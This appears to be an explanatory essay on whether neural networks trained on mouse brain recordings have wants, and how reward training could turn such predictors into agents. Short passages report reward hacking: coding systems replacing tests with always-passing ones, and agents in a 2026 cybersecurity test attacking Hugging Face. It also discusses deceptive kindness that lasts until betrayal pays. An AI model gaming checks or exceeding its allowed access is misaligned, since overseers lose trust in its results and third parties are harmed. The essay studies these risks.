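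If a rollout is thirsty, it is hard to say what it is thirsty for. Its thirst falls when an experimenter changes the water input from 0 to 1, and actual water would have no effect. We could say that it wants simulated water, or that it wants real water, as someone who dreams of being thirsty does. But the dreamer has drunk real water before, while the network's only link to water is through recordings of a mouse that drank it.

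| Candidate | Do its own states cause the later ones? | What would lower its thirst? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in a file | No | Nothing, since it has no current thirst |
| One-step prediction | Hardly, because the recording replaces them | Water that the recorded mouse drank |
| Rollout | Yes | Setting the water input to 1 |
| Simulation with a body at a real spout | Yes, and they also affect the world | A real drop that its sensor detects |

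A body gives the simulation its own link to water. Mandelbaum regards this as the easy part, since anyone who could copy a brain could presumably also supply inputs, outputs and things to interact with. Searle thought a body would make no difference. He imagined the person from the Chinese room inside a robot, receiving symbols from its camera and sending others to its motors without knowing what any of them meant, and concluded that the robot had no mental states. His opponents reply that the person is only one part of the robot, and that we shouldn't expect a part to have the wants of the whole. When a mouse wants water, for example, we seldom say that its hypothalamus wants water.

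Someone could replace the water sensor with one that detects paraffin and fill the bottle with paraffin. The reply has the odd consequence that the same weights, running the same computation, would then keep the tongue at the spout licking for paraffin.

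## Tests that could separate predicting a want from having one

Licking reveals little about wants, because a machine could lick for paraffin as readily as for water. Psychologists face the same difficulty with rats. A rat that presses a lever that delivers food may want the food, or it may press the lever out of habit.

### Making a reward worthless

Outcome devaluation is the standard test of whether an animal acts to get a reward. Experimenters train a rat to press a lever for a reward, then make the reward worthless to the rat somewhere away from the lever. Finally they bring back the lever but give no rewards, because a rat that tasted one could dislike it and learn on the spot to stop pressing. A rat that was pressing to get the reward should now press less.

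Christopher Adams ran a classic version in 1982. Some rats earned 100 sugar pellets by pressing a lever, and others earned 500. After some rats in each group ate pellets, Adams injected them with lithium chloride to make them sick. When the rats could press the lever again but earned no pellets, the sickened rats from the 100-pellet group pressed less than rats that still liked pellets. The sickened rats from the 500-pellet group pressed about as much as before, so their pressing had become a habit.

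*Stimulus control of habits* describes a newer case, in which 20 rats learned to press a different lever for each of two signals. The sickened rats ate far fewer pellets, yet in the unrewarded test they chose the correct lever and pressed it as much as the healthy ones. They pressed less once pellets were available again. Training conditions matter as well as the amount of training. In *Ethanol Seeking by Long Evans Rats Is Not Always a Goal-Directed Behavior*, three groups earned the same number of rewards under different conditions, but devaluation reduced unrewarded pressing in only two of them.

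Experimenters can also devalue a reward by letting the animal eat its fill. In *Chronic alcohol drinking persistently suppresses thalamostriatal excitation of cholinergic neurons*, rats learned to press one lever for food pellets and another for sugar solution. They then had free access to one of these for an hour, followed by ten minutes with both levers and no rewards. The score is

$$\text{index} = \frac{L_{\text{valued}} - L_{\text{devalued}}}{L_{\text{valued}} + L_{\text{devalued}}}$$

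where $L$ is the number of presses on each lever. A rat that presses 40 times for the reward it still wants and 10 times for the other scores 0.6. A rat that presses both equally scores 0.

In a devaluation test, an accurate brain predictor would get the same result as the rat it predicts. After experimenters devalue the rat's food, the best forecast is that the rat will keep pressing the lever if it presses out of habit, and slow down if it presses to get the food. The test therefore shows whether the network models this rat accurately. To learn anything about the network's own wants, experimenters would have to give the network a body and devalue something that the body obtains.

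### A need the animal has never had

Devaluation takes away a value that the animal has already experienced. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) instead gave a cue a value that the animal had never experienced. Whenever a metal lever slid into the cage, the researchers squirted water as salty as the Dead Sea into the rats' mouths, and the rats learned to shrink away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to deplete the rats' sodium, which had never been depleted before. When the lever next appeared, the rats went up to it and gnawed it, although water that salty had always tasted disgusting to them.

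*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* explains that salt suits this experiment because laboratory animals almost never run short of sodium on their normal diet. It describes an earlier experiment in which a cue for salt likewise changed from repellent to attractive. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* adds that rats short of sodium will also work for salt without any chance to relearn its value. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Frederick Toates proposed in the 1980s that a cue's pull depends on the animal's current bodily state as well as on what it has learned. For example, a cue for food is more compelling when the animal is hungry.

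Suppose that a network has learned only from rats with plenty of sodium. Let $m$ be a rat's tendency to approach the salt lever (negative if it backs away), and let $h$ be its shortage of sodium:

$$m = -4 + g\,h$$

In every recording $h$ is 0, so $m$ is −4 whatever the value of $g$. A rat with $g = 0$ would always avoid the lever, but in a rat with $g = 6$, a shortage of 1 would raise $m$ to 2 and the rat would approach. The recordings fit both rats perfectly. The real rat's $g$ presumably comes from circuits that its genome specifies, and the network has no access to the genome.

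García Alanis, Alizadeh and colleagues make this point about brain models in general in *Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics* (2026). If an input stays at zero throughout the recordings, the recordings contain no information about a parameter that only multiplies that input. In a simulation, they trained two otherwise identical networks on 60 artificial systems that could each settle into either of two states. One network learned from undisturbed systems and the other from systems that the researchers had pushed with an outside input. They then adapted both networks to 20 new systems by adjusting only three numbers. With only two to five measurements per new system, the network trained on pushed systems better predicted how the new ones would respond to a push. The pushes helped mainly by revealing the effect of the input, and less by taking the systems into rarely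 visited states. The measurements were exact, unlike real brain recordings.

The network could still get the salt test right in a few ways. It might have learned from data on hunger and thirst that needs make cues more attractive, and applied the same rule to salt. Some of the rats in its training data might have been short of sodium. Or the researchers might have built in a model of the sodium circuit. The forecast also has to come before the lever appears, because once a depleted rat starts moving towards the lever, its brain activity will reveal what it is about to do. A network that passed would have a good model of the rat's drive, but it might not have a drive of its own.

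### Agent or device

Several researchers have tried to replace this kind of experiment with a number that would apply to any system. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, give a formula in the spirit of Dennett's view that a system has desires if attributing them explains its behaviour well. They compare two ways of describing a system. A device follows a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent has a goal and usually takes the best action for it. If both descriptions are equally likely at the start, then

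$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

where $M_g$ is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over possible goals, and $M_d$ is its probability averaged over possible rules.

One test compared two descriptions of a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons, either as a device or as an agent. When the triangle ran in circles, the device description was much more likely. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away.

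Imagine a machine that chooses between two spouts at each of 24 tones and always picks the wet one. The agent description has a single goal, getting water, and an unknown error rate $\epsilon$ that could be anything from 0 to 1. It gives the 24 choices a probability of

$$M_g = \int_0^1 (1-\epsilon)^{24}\,d\epsilon = \frac{1}{25}$$

The device description needs a separate rule for each room the machine visits. If the machine stays in one room, where the left spout is always the wet one, "go left" also has a probability of 1/25, and the machine is equally likely to be an agent or a device. If it visits four rooms six times each, and the wet spout differs between rooms, the device description needs four rules. Its probability falls to $(1/7)^4$, or 1/2,401, and the probability that the machine is an agent rises to 99 per cent.

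Now suppose that a brain predictor has no body and only forecasts the choices of a mouse that always finds the wet spout in the same four rooms. Its forecasts don't affect the water, so if it wanted water, all forecasts would serve that want equally well. Under the agent description, the probability of its 24 forecasts is therefore $(1/2)^{24}$. Under the device description it is still 1 in 2,401, so the probability that the predictor is an agent that wants water is about 1 in 7,000.

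If the same network controlled the machine, it would score 99 per cent, even if it chose each spout by predicting what a mouse would do. A rollout in a simulated room would score just as high. Orseau and colleagues accept a similar consequence. They note that one of the networks in the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the board, but that "it wants to win" is a far shorter description of it than a list of its weights.

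Changing the recording might not expose the simulation either. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned and went to another. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent description to include occasional changes of goal, it beat the device description by a wide margin. If someone loaded a recording of a sated mouse halfway through a session, the network would look like an agent that had lost interest in water. The device description would win only if the network's apparent goal changed often.

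Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, point out that Orseau's group tested the formula only in small grids. They propose measuring how much more likely a policy is to result from optimising for a random reward than from picking a policy at random. They train a classifier to estimate this ratio, but their clearest results so far also come from toy environments, with ten states.

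### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of a system that doesn't meet this definition, a thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, which makes the room colder.

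The thirsty-mouse predictor also fails when it has no body. Rewarding one of its predictions with water would not change its outputs, even after further training on the same recordings. If a laboratory instead changes what happens when the mice lick, the mice will adapt to get water, and a network trained on new recordings will predict their new behaviour without itself having adapted to get water.

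The network might pass the test if it had a body. Suppose licking now shuts the water valve and pressing a lever opens it. If the training data included mice that had adapted to similar changes, the network could recognise the situation and start pressing the lever. It would then meet the definition, although it might only be predicting what a mouse would do if its spout stopped working. Passing this way would be harder if the change were one that no recorded mouse had faced.

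*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) raises a different problem with the method of Kenton and colleagues, which requires a causal diagram in which some variables stand for mechanisms, such as what the lever does. No rule determines what counts as a mechanism, and the same situation can contain an agent in one diagram and none in another. The method also assumes that some variables represent the agents' goals, and MacDermott and colleagues consider it too theoretical to apply in practice.

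A theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which Levine explains, shows what passing many such tests would require. An agent that does nearly as well as possible under a wide enough range of changes must behave in a way that reveals an approximately correct causal model of what affects its goal. For example, experimenters could vary how often the left spout gives water and see when a machine switches to it from the right one. If it switches when the left spout's rate reaches 30 per cent, it is acting as though the right spout gives water 30 per cent of the time. The theorem does not establish whether the machine stores this estimate. It also assumes that we know the goal. As Levine notes, the same behaviour can fit many combinations of a goal and a model of the world. A machine that keeps licking a dry spout may want water and expect it, or it may just be disposed to lick.

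### How well a goal predicts the actions

MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal. For a series of separate choices among $n$ actions, their measure amounts to

$$G = \max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \pi_\beta(a \mid s) - \log_2 \tfrac{1}{n}\right], \qquad \pi_\beta(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta\,U(s,a)}$$

Here $U(s,a)$ is how much action $a$ contributes to the goal in situation $s$, and $\beta$ is how strongly the imagined agent favours better actions. The policy $\pi_\beta$ is otherwise as random as possible, which is why the measure involves entropy. The second term is the score for guessing at random.

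If a machine chooses the wet spout of two on 90 per cent of tones, the best value of $\beta$ makes $\pi_\beta$ do the same, and

$$G = 0.9\log_2 0.9 + 0.1\log_2 0.1 + 1 \approx 0.53 \text{ bits per choice}$$

A machine that always chose the wet spout would score 1, and one that chose at random would score 0.

A predictor without a body scores 0 for the goal of getting water, because $U$ is the same for all its outputs and $\pi_\beta$ therefore predicts them no better than chance. It scores well for the goal of forecasting accurately, because its outputs affect accuracy. The result therefore depends on which goal the experimenters test.

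If the network has a body, its score depends on its choices, and a perfect simulation of the mouse gets the same score as the mouse. Much simpler systems can also score well. If the water is always at the left spout, a machine that can only turn left scores 1 bit per choice. Experimenters would have to move the water around, as with the four rooms, to show that the machine can't do anything else.

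### Looking inside the network

These measures all depend on behaviour, so none of them can distinguish a real agent from a simulated one that behaves the same way. Neuroscientists can examine a network far more easily than a brain, and *Noema* (Adeli, 2026) describes a model built partly for such examination. The model, also called Noema, was trained separately on two fMRI datasets. It can predict the brain's response to an image or fill in missing activity. For a given image, a researcher can also alter the activity it predicts in one brain region and see how its predictions for the others change. When people see the same image repeatedly, activity in their brain regions varies together, and Noema's predicted changes matched this pattern more closely than a simple linear model's did.

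But regions can vary together without affecting each other. Suppose that regions A and B both become more active when a person is hungry, and that each also varies randomly by as much as it varies with hunger. The best prediction is that B rises by half as much as A. If a researcher raises A by 2 in a model that has learned this, B goes up by 1, but stimulating A in a real brain would not change B. Noema could pass Adeli's comparison whether or not it has learned causes, so to find out, researchers would need to compare it with a brain that was actually stimulated.

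Good predictions can also come from unusual internal workings. In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) showed moving gratings and other drifting patterns to Wang and colleagues' mouse-vision network. They recorded its artificial neurons at each stage of processing and compared them with neurons in the retina and primary visual cortex of mice.

The network's middle stage, which carries information forward in time, was the most similar to visual cortex, averaging 0.53 across four standard measures, compared with 0.21 to 0.32 for the earlier layers. Some artificial neurons in those layers responded strongly to everything and had no counterpart in the mouse. A later stage predicted accurately by combining many narrowly specialised features, which is also unlike the cortex. Bertram and colleagues call the network a "partial digital twin". They examined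 only vision in one model, but if a network can predict visual neurons this well by partly different means, we can't assume that it would reproduce thirst the way the mouse does.

Testing models on a new task can reveal such differences. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes leading models that seemed to predict neural activity equally well. Their performance differed when researchers used them to design images meant to make neurons in monkeys fire at particular rates.

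### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts well has learned what produces its data. They trained a transformer on simulated planets orbiting their suns until it could predict orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples giving the force on a planet at each point in its orbit. A network that had learned Newton's laws should have needed few examples to get the forces right. This one predicted them badly. The formula that best fitted its predictions made no physical sense and changed depending on which solar systems the researchers used.

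Their method could be applied to thirst. One mouse might go an hour without water, while another goes three hours and then drinks until it is exactly as thirsty as the first. Researchers could give each level of thirst an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, train the predictor on a few labelled recordings, and see how it labels the rest. They would repeat this with many sets of labels. If the network organises its data by thirst, it should almost always give these two mice the same label, and should often give different labels to mice with different levels of thirst. A network that tracks only the time since the session began would fail this test.

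The network might also represent a very thirsty mouse and a fairly thirsty one the same way, because both are about to lick. Vafa and colleagues found that networks trained on the board game Othello similarly tended to group positions by their legal next moves instead of by the whole board.

A network trained to predict can sometimes learn the underlying law. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the original network's failure to do so to how the planets' positions were encoded and how many past positions the network could use. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added noise to the training inputs so that errors would not build up. Given a long history, the network then fitted an ellipse to the planet's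 path and extended it. When they limited its input to the last few positions, it represented the gravitational force.

Giving a brain predictor only a short history would help if the recordings include the thirst neurons. Recent activity would then contain a good measure of thirst, and the short history would push the network to use that measure instead of counting trials. If the recordings contain no sign of present thirst, the network can estimate thirst only from how much the mouse has drunk, and a short history would remove that information.

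### Four tests for a thirsty machine

This proposed protocol combines these ideas. A network is trained on brain recordings from mice that could get water by licking a spout or pressing a lever, and its weights are then frozen. It controls a mechanical tongue and a lever-pressing arm on a machine with a water tank, and it receives a report of each drop. A gauge measures how empty the tank is, and its signal replaces the activity of the mouse's thirst neurons in the network's input. Each run starts with a few seconds of recorded mouse brain activity.

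The network might be a cue-follower that has learned to lick after tones if it has been licking recently. It might be a mouse simulator that tracks thirst and does what a mouse that thirsty would do. Or it might be a water seeker that does whatever it expects to fill the tank.

Another test is a version of outcome devaluation, in which the machine's need for water is removed before its behaviour is measured. The experimenter fills its tank through a pipe at the back, then sounds 20 tones with the spout dry. Suppose thirsty mice licked after 90 per cent of tones and sated mice after 10 per cent. A machine that had been licking only in response to the tone should still lick about 18 times. One that simulates a mouse should lick about twice, and one that seeks water should hardly lick at all. The test can't distinguish the simulator from the water seeker, because both should lick so rarely.

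Another test is to change what the actions do, so that when the tank is low, licking shuts the valve and pressing the lever opens it. None of the recorded mice faced this arrangement. The cue-follower will go on licking. The mouse simulator should switch about as slowly as a mouse, which experimenters can measure by testing new mice in the same situation. If the mice take 30 tones to switch to the lever and the network takes 5, the network is doing something other than predicting mice. However, a water seeker that learned slowly could still look like a mouse simulator.

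One test is to replace the network's record of recent activity with a recording from a sated mouse while the tank is low. The cue-follower should stop licking, because the new record contains no licks, while a water seeker should continue, because the tank is still low. The mouse simulator has to weigh the record against the gauge. If the record favours a sated mouse by 9 to 1 and the gauge favours a thirsty one by 4 to 1, the odds of thirst are 4 to 9, a probability of about 31 per cent, and the simulator should lick after about 35 per cent of tones. The test can distinguish the simulator from a water seeker only if the thirst signal was somewhat unreliable in the training data, because a simulator trained on a very reliable signal would rely on the gauge and keep licking too.

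**Altering the internal drive variable.** Experimenters could use a decoder to find the activity pattern in the network that tracks thirst, then strengthen it without changing the inputs. As a control, they could strengthen an unrelated pattern by the same amount. In a cue-follower, the decoder may find only a correlate of thirst, such as the time since the session began, and strengthening it should have no consistent effect on the search for water. In a mouse simulator, licking, pressing and the predicted activity of other thirst-sensitive neurons should all rise together, as they did when Allen and colleagues switched on thirst neurons in sated mice. A water seeker should do more of whichever action currently brings water. If only licking increases, even when only the lever brings water, the pattern is probably a command to lick rather than a drive.

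| Test | Cue-follower | Mouse simulator | Water seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the tank, leave the spout dry | Keeps licking | Licks rarely | Licks rarely |
| Swap the effects of licking and pressing | Keeps licking | Switches about as slowly as a mouse | May switch sooner than a mouse |
| Replace the record with a sated mouse's | Stops | Licks after about 35% of tones | Keeps working for water |
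| Strengthen the thirst variable | No consistent search for water | More licking and pressing, as in a thirsty mouse | More of whatever brings water |

A functionalist might say that the mouse simulator already wants water, since it has a state that rises with need, falls with water and drives behaviour. For someone with that view, the first and fourth tests matter most. Someone who thinks wanting water means pursuing it, regardless of what a mouse would do, should care more about the second and third. A pleasure theorist could not learn from any of the four whether the machine feels anything.

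Experimenters should also run the first two tests on the mice themselves. Adams's rats that had already earned 500 pellets kept pressing for food that had made them sick, and nobody concludes that those rats wanted nothing. If the mice's licking were just as habitual, a network that kept licking with a full tank might be simulating them perfectly.

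## How a predictor could come to act as an agent, and whether to trust it

A network that simulates a mouse stops looking for water when the mouse would stop. Engineers could change that by holding the network's input at one motivational state, letting its predicted motor signals control a body, giving it a lasting memory, or training it further by reward. These changes put the goal in different places, which affects how someone could later remove it.

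### Holding thirst constant

At a working spout, the toy animal soon settles into licking on every third step, so it takes about 333 drops in 1,000 steps. If an engineer gives the repaired network a tongue at the same spout but holds the thirst reading it receives at 8, which is above its threshold for licking, the network licks at every step and takes 1,000 drops, because drinking doesn't change the reading.

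The engineer's only change is to hold the thirst reading constant, which stops the drive from switching itself off. The constant reading keeps the network predicting a thirsty mouse, and the weights determine what that mouse does about its thirst. The endless thirst disappears as soon as the engineer lets the reading vary again. Without a body, fixing the reading produces only an endless rollout of a thirsty mouse's activity. It may also work less well in a network that receives its own recent history, because no recorded mouse was still thirsty after hundreds of drops and the network might respond as if the reading were faulty.

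Developers do something similar when they give a chatbot a system prompt, a standing instruction it receives at the start of every conversation. A goal that exists only in the prompt is lost when the prompt is removed. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) describes a hopeful picture in which a very capable chatbot puts its user's long-term interests first simply because the system prompt tells it to. Byrnes doesn't believe this picture, because he expects the most capable future systems to get their aims from reward instead.

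### Turning predictions into movements

A language model that predicts the next letter will be "a" will write "a" when it is generating text. Byrnes calls this a magical transmutation of observations into behaviour, because nothing like it happens in people. Someone who expects to hear a word is predicting a sound, but saying the word requires sending commands to the larynx. In his view, people copy others only when they want to. A teenager may take up skateboarding because someone they admire does it, and avoid it if someone they despise does.

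Brain predictors fall between these cases. Predicted activity in the motor areas describes commands to muscles, so a decoder can turn it into movement, which it can't do with predicted activity in the visual cortex. The engineer adds the decoder, a body and sensors that report the results. If the machine then pursues water, the goal depends on the whole loop of the network's thirst variable, the tongue it drives and the sensor reports of water that lower it.

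Unplugging the tongue ends the pursuit of water but doesn't change the weights or the thirst variable, and the licking starts again when someone plugs the tongue back in. The unplugged network can be identical to the network before it ever had a tongue. So anyone who says the unplugged network still wants water, like the patient too weak to swallow, must either accept that it wanted water all along or explain why its history makes a difference.

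### Memory that outlasts a run

Without a lasting memory, the machine starts every run from whatever recording someone loads. If it could keep notes between runs, it could record that the left spout was dry and try the right one the next day. An unfinished plan would survive a restart, and part of the goal would be in the notes. Deleting them would end that plan, but the machine could form a new one if the next run started from a recording of a thirsty brain.

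Byrnes doubts that notes can support much learning. In the comments on his *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI is artificial superintelligence), he imagines people from a century before linear algebra trying to invent it, each working for an hour and leaving notes for the next. He thinks they would fail however good the notes were, because an hour is too short to absorb so many new concepts and then add to them. A system that keeps learning for a long time would have to change its weights, and it would need a way to choose which changes to keep. Errors would build up if it kept whatever seemed right. Keeping whatever worked would require an objective to define what counts as working, and Byrnes expects that objective to gradually replace the character learned by imitation.

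Suppose each update replaced 1 per cent of what remained from imitation. After 300 updates, only about 5 per cent would be left. This assumes that nothing renews the original character, which Byrnes's critics dispute. One reader points out that people choose subgoals that fit their values, and usually notice when achieving a subgoal conflicts with them. A system that learned this way would choose its updates partly by its inherited character. Another reader thinks it more likely than not that continuing to train for good character as the system learns would be enough. Byrnes replied by asking where the training data for the updates would come from.

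He also argues that a language model can imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but not the process that takes Joe from one to the other. Five years of brain recordings might contain more of that process than text does, but they would cover only what the volunteers happened to learn. If a network did change its weights as it ran, someone would need a copy of the old weights to undo what it had learned, because deleting its notes would not be enough.

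### Reward after prediction

Language models are an existing example of predictors that developers train further by reward. Post-training usually includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward the model for answers that people prefer. More recently, developers have also rewarded models for correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as mathematical ones.

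Byrnes argues that about 99 per cent of a language model's ability still comes from imitation. He gives an example, with numbers he describes as guesses, in which an untrained model would produce a certain difficult proof with probability $10^{-50}$. Learning to predict text raises the probability to 0.1 per cent, human feedback raises it to 1 per cent, and checkable rewards raise it to 30 per cent. The probability doubles 164 times in total, and 156 of those doublings, or 95 per cent, come from learning to predict text. Byrnes accepts that the balance could change as reward training grows, and a reader of his 2026 post objected that it was already changing.

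But a system's goals may not come from the same source as its abilities. Raising the chance that a network seeks water from 50 to 99 per cent takes less than one doubling of that chance. In Marks and colleagues' coin-toss experiment, the preference for one outcome appeared only after post-training.

How much reward changes a predictor depends on how far developers let it move. In training from human feedback, they often add a penalty for departing from the original predictions. For a single choice, the new policy $\pi$ maximises

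$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[r(a)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0(a)$ is the predictor's original probability for action $a$, $r(a)$ is the reward, $D_{KL}$ measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a lick earns a reward of 1 and doing nothing earns 0. Training then multiplies the odds of a lick by $e^2$, or about 7.4, if $\beta = 0.5$, and by about 22,000 if $\beta = 0.1$.

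| State in the network's input | Licks before reward training | Large penalty ($\beta = 0.5$) | Small penalty ($\beta = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | 90% | 98.5% | Over 99.9% |
| Sated | 10% | 45% | Over 99.9% |

With the large penalty, the network still behaves differently when the recording shows a sated mouse, but with the small one it licks regardless of the mouse's state. It has then stopped simulating mice and instead acts to collect water. Byrnes compares training from human feedback to a gentle thumb on the scale, but he expects reward to play a much larger role in future systems, building behaviour from scratch.

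The goal is now in the weights, and it remains there when the reward stops. To remove it, engineers would have to restore the old weights or train the network again. The goal may also differ from the one they intended. If the reward depends on a sensor, the network may learn to wet the sensor without filling the tank, much as coding systems have learned to replace a program's tests with ones that always pass. If the water was always on the left during training, the network may have learned to go left instead of to find water.

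In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A report by the AI evaluator METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes this as an extended form of reward hacking, in which a system trained by reward finds an unintended way to get it.

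### A model of a decent person

One hope is that a predictor that models a decent person would behave decently if it came to act as an agent. *Large language models suggest a path to ems*, a LessWrong post about emulated minds, recommends taking the training data from kind people who are not psychopaths.

Byrnes shares some of this hope. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading*, he imagines a file that perfectly simulates a very smart, nice adult. Nobody can interpret the file, and changing it mostly just breaks it. He thinks this would be very good for safety, because many fast copies of that person could take their time working out how to build safe AI. He worries more about copies that people understand well enough to modify. Someone might give one a cortex with ten times as many neurons, or replace all its innate drives with a drive to raise a company's share price.

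A brain predictor would be about as hard to interpret as Byrnes's file, but unlike the file, it could be modified. Anyone with the weights could train them further by reward without understanding how they work.

Whether to trust the predictor also depends on whose brain it imitates. The approach in *WBE and DRL* imitates an average brain, so at best it would inherit average decency. Someone who behaves well in ordinary life may not do so with far more power. Readers raise this objection to *A world of competing human emulations*, which describes a world its author would like to live in, and they point to the history of people abusing power over others. The author proposes emulating more than ten people at first, and eventually perhaps everyone, so that the rest could restrain any who behaved badly.

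Another reader expects a fast copy to drift from the original's values. At 100 times normal speed, it would live through ten years in about five weeks. The author replies that people usually endorse how their values have changed, but another reader suspects they do so mostly because they judge the change by their new values. Freezing the weights would prevent much of this drift, but also most of the learning that makes a fast copy useful.

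### Preferences as a target

Superimitation is a proposal to extract a person's preferences from a model of their brain and use them as the goal of an AI system. The model would serve as evidence about what the person wants and would not have to act itself. The system that pursued the extracted preferences could be far more capable than the person.

Mineault and colleagues discuss a related idea, in which researchers would infer the brain's reward functions from behaviour, brain structure and neural recordings. They would then build the useful ones into AI systems and leave out those behind aggression, power-seeking and sycophancy. Mineault and colleagues stress that the right values for an AI system may differ from a human's, since some human rewards, such as a taste for sugar, would be undesirable in a machine.

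Knowing someone's reward function perfectly might not be enough to know what they want. Byrnes points out that people avoid addictive drugs, which would be very rewarding, because they don't want to become addicted. Neural recordings might reveal more about preferences than behaviour alone does, but researchers would still have to decide which of a person's states count. Someone recorded while hungry, angry or tired has preferences they might reject the next morning.

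The emulation post suggests that a person's values may be about as complex as the person's mind, in which case the only exact way to evaluate them would be to run the mind. Extracting the values would then still require trusting the model. One reader replies that this depends on a disputed question in metaethics, which is whether there are facts about how to turn conflicting emotions and drives into consistent preferences. If there are, researchers could use those facts without running an emulation, and an emulated person might never discover them.

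### Predicting kindness without sympathy

Byrnes's main reason for distrust is that an agent can understand other people perfectly without caring about them. *Foom & Doom 2* describes a hypothetical person with no social drives who sees Ahmed in a queue and learns that people who wait there get ice cream. This makes them want to join the queue only if they like ice cream. If they learn that Ahmed is sad, they know another fact about him but don't want to comfort him.

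Most people do react, and *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) attributes this to innate circuits in the steering subsystem that underlie compassion, friendship, spite and the sense of justice. *Social drives 1* calls the drive behind compassion "Sympathy Reward". If kindness and spite depend on the same group of instincts, it may be hard to copy one without the other. As with thirst, a network trained mostly on the cortex would learn the effects of sympathy but not its source.

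This may not matter much while the network only imitates. If the brain activity that follows the sight of a sad face usually leads to helping, a network that predicts that activity and controls a body will tend to help. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* accepts that imitators in general are not ruthless by default, because the people they imitate are not. Byrnes predicts ruthlessness in systems that learn what to do from reward.

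The missing circuits matter once reward training begins. Suppose the network helps someone 90 per cent of the time, and engineers then give it a reward of 1 for carrying on with its work instead. With $\beta = 0.5$, it will help only 55 per cent of the time. In a person, sympathy might supply a reward of about 1 for helping, which would cancel the other reward and keep the rate at 90 per cent, but the network has no such reward unless someone builds one.

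Engineers could reward kind behaviour directly, but Byrnes doubts this would be enough. A system that will stay kind and one that will be kind only until betrayal benefits it behave the same way before that point, so rewarding kind behaviour strengthens both tendencies.

Pure imitation has a similar problem wherever the recordings include few relevant examples. In everyday life, kindness and self-interest usually point the same way, so we can't tell from most recordings which of them a person would follow if they conflicted. Say a volunteer had 20 chances to cheat without being caught, and never took one. Someone who cheats 14 per cent of the time would have about a 5 per cent chance of doing the same. Even if the volunteer would never cheat, the network has only 20 examples to learn this from, and Thiergart's doubt about unfamiliar situations applies to any temptation that nobody recorded.

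One objection to Byrnes is that empathy might arise without a special drive. *Against empathy-by-default* quotes this view and argues against it. On this view, a brain can't experience the reward for every possible state, so it has to learn to predict reward in states it has never been in. A model that has learned that one's own pain is bad might then respond the same way to someone else's. But in an animal that keeps learning, later rewards would correct that response. If the animal predicts a reward of −4 on seeing another's pain and receives 0 each time, a learning rate of one half moves the prediction to −2, then −1, then −0.5. Something has to keep renewing the response, and for Byrnes that is the innate drive. In a frozen network, whose weights no longer change, nothing would correct the response, so accidental empathy could last.

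A reader of the 2026 post suggested that people do open-ended work without becoming ruthless because they have social instincts, and that imitating people at work on long tasks might capture the effect of those instincts without anyone understanding them. This seems more plausible if the recordings include the steering subsystem and cover many situations where kindness conflicts with gain. Byrnes would rather learn how the circuits behind these instincts work and write a reward function that does the same job, which he describes as an unsolved problem.

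### A predictor without drives as a tool

Others see the lack of drives as an advantage. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction. They respond to six opposing arguments, most of which involve a subroutine inside the imitator.

A brain predictor that only outputs numbers has no evident reason to resist being switched off or to gather resources. Neuroscientists who use one to plan experiments need short rollouts and frozen weights, and they don't need to attach a body. The LessWrong post on emulated minds adds that even a human-level model without long-term memory would be very useful.

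But the advantage depends as much on how people use the network as on the network itself. A rollout of an ambitious person, if given internet access, would probably do ambitious things, even if the weights had no goal of their own. Anyone who obtains the weights can also add the body, memory or reward that the laboratory left out. So the case for using a predictor as a tool is strong if the laboratory controls access to the weights, and much weaker if it publishes them.

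How people should treat such a model depends on which of these views is right. If it only predicts, it is a scientific instrument, and the duties that matter are to the people whose brains it learned from, including protecting their privacy. If a rollout or a machine with a body really wants water, holding its thirst at 8 frustrates that want at every step. This would be serious if the thirst also feels unpleasant, so experimenters should avoid doing it without good reason. A faithful model of a decent person might deserve the protections that person has, and a reader of the emulation post fears that owners of private servers could secretly do anything they liked to such models. If reward training has given the network goals of its own, people should limit what it can reach and monitor it. They might still owe it some consideration, since a dangerous system can also have wants that matter.
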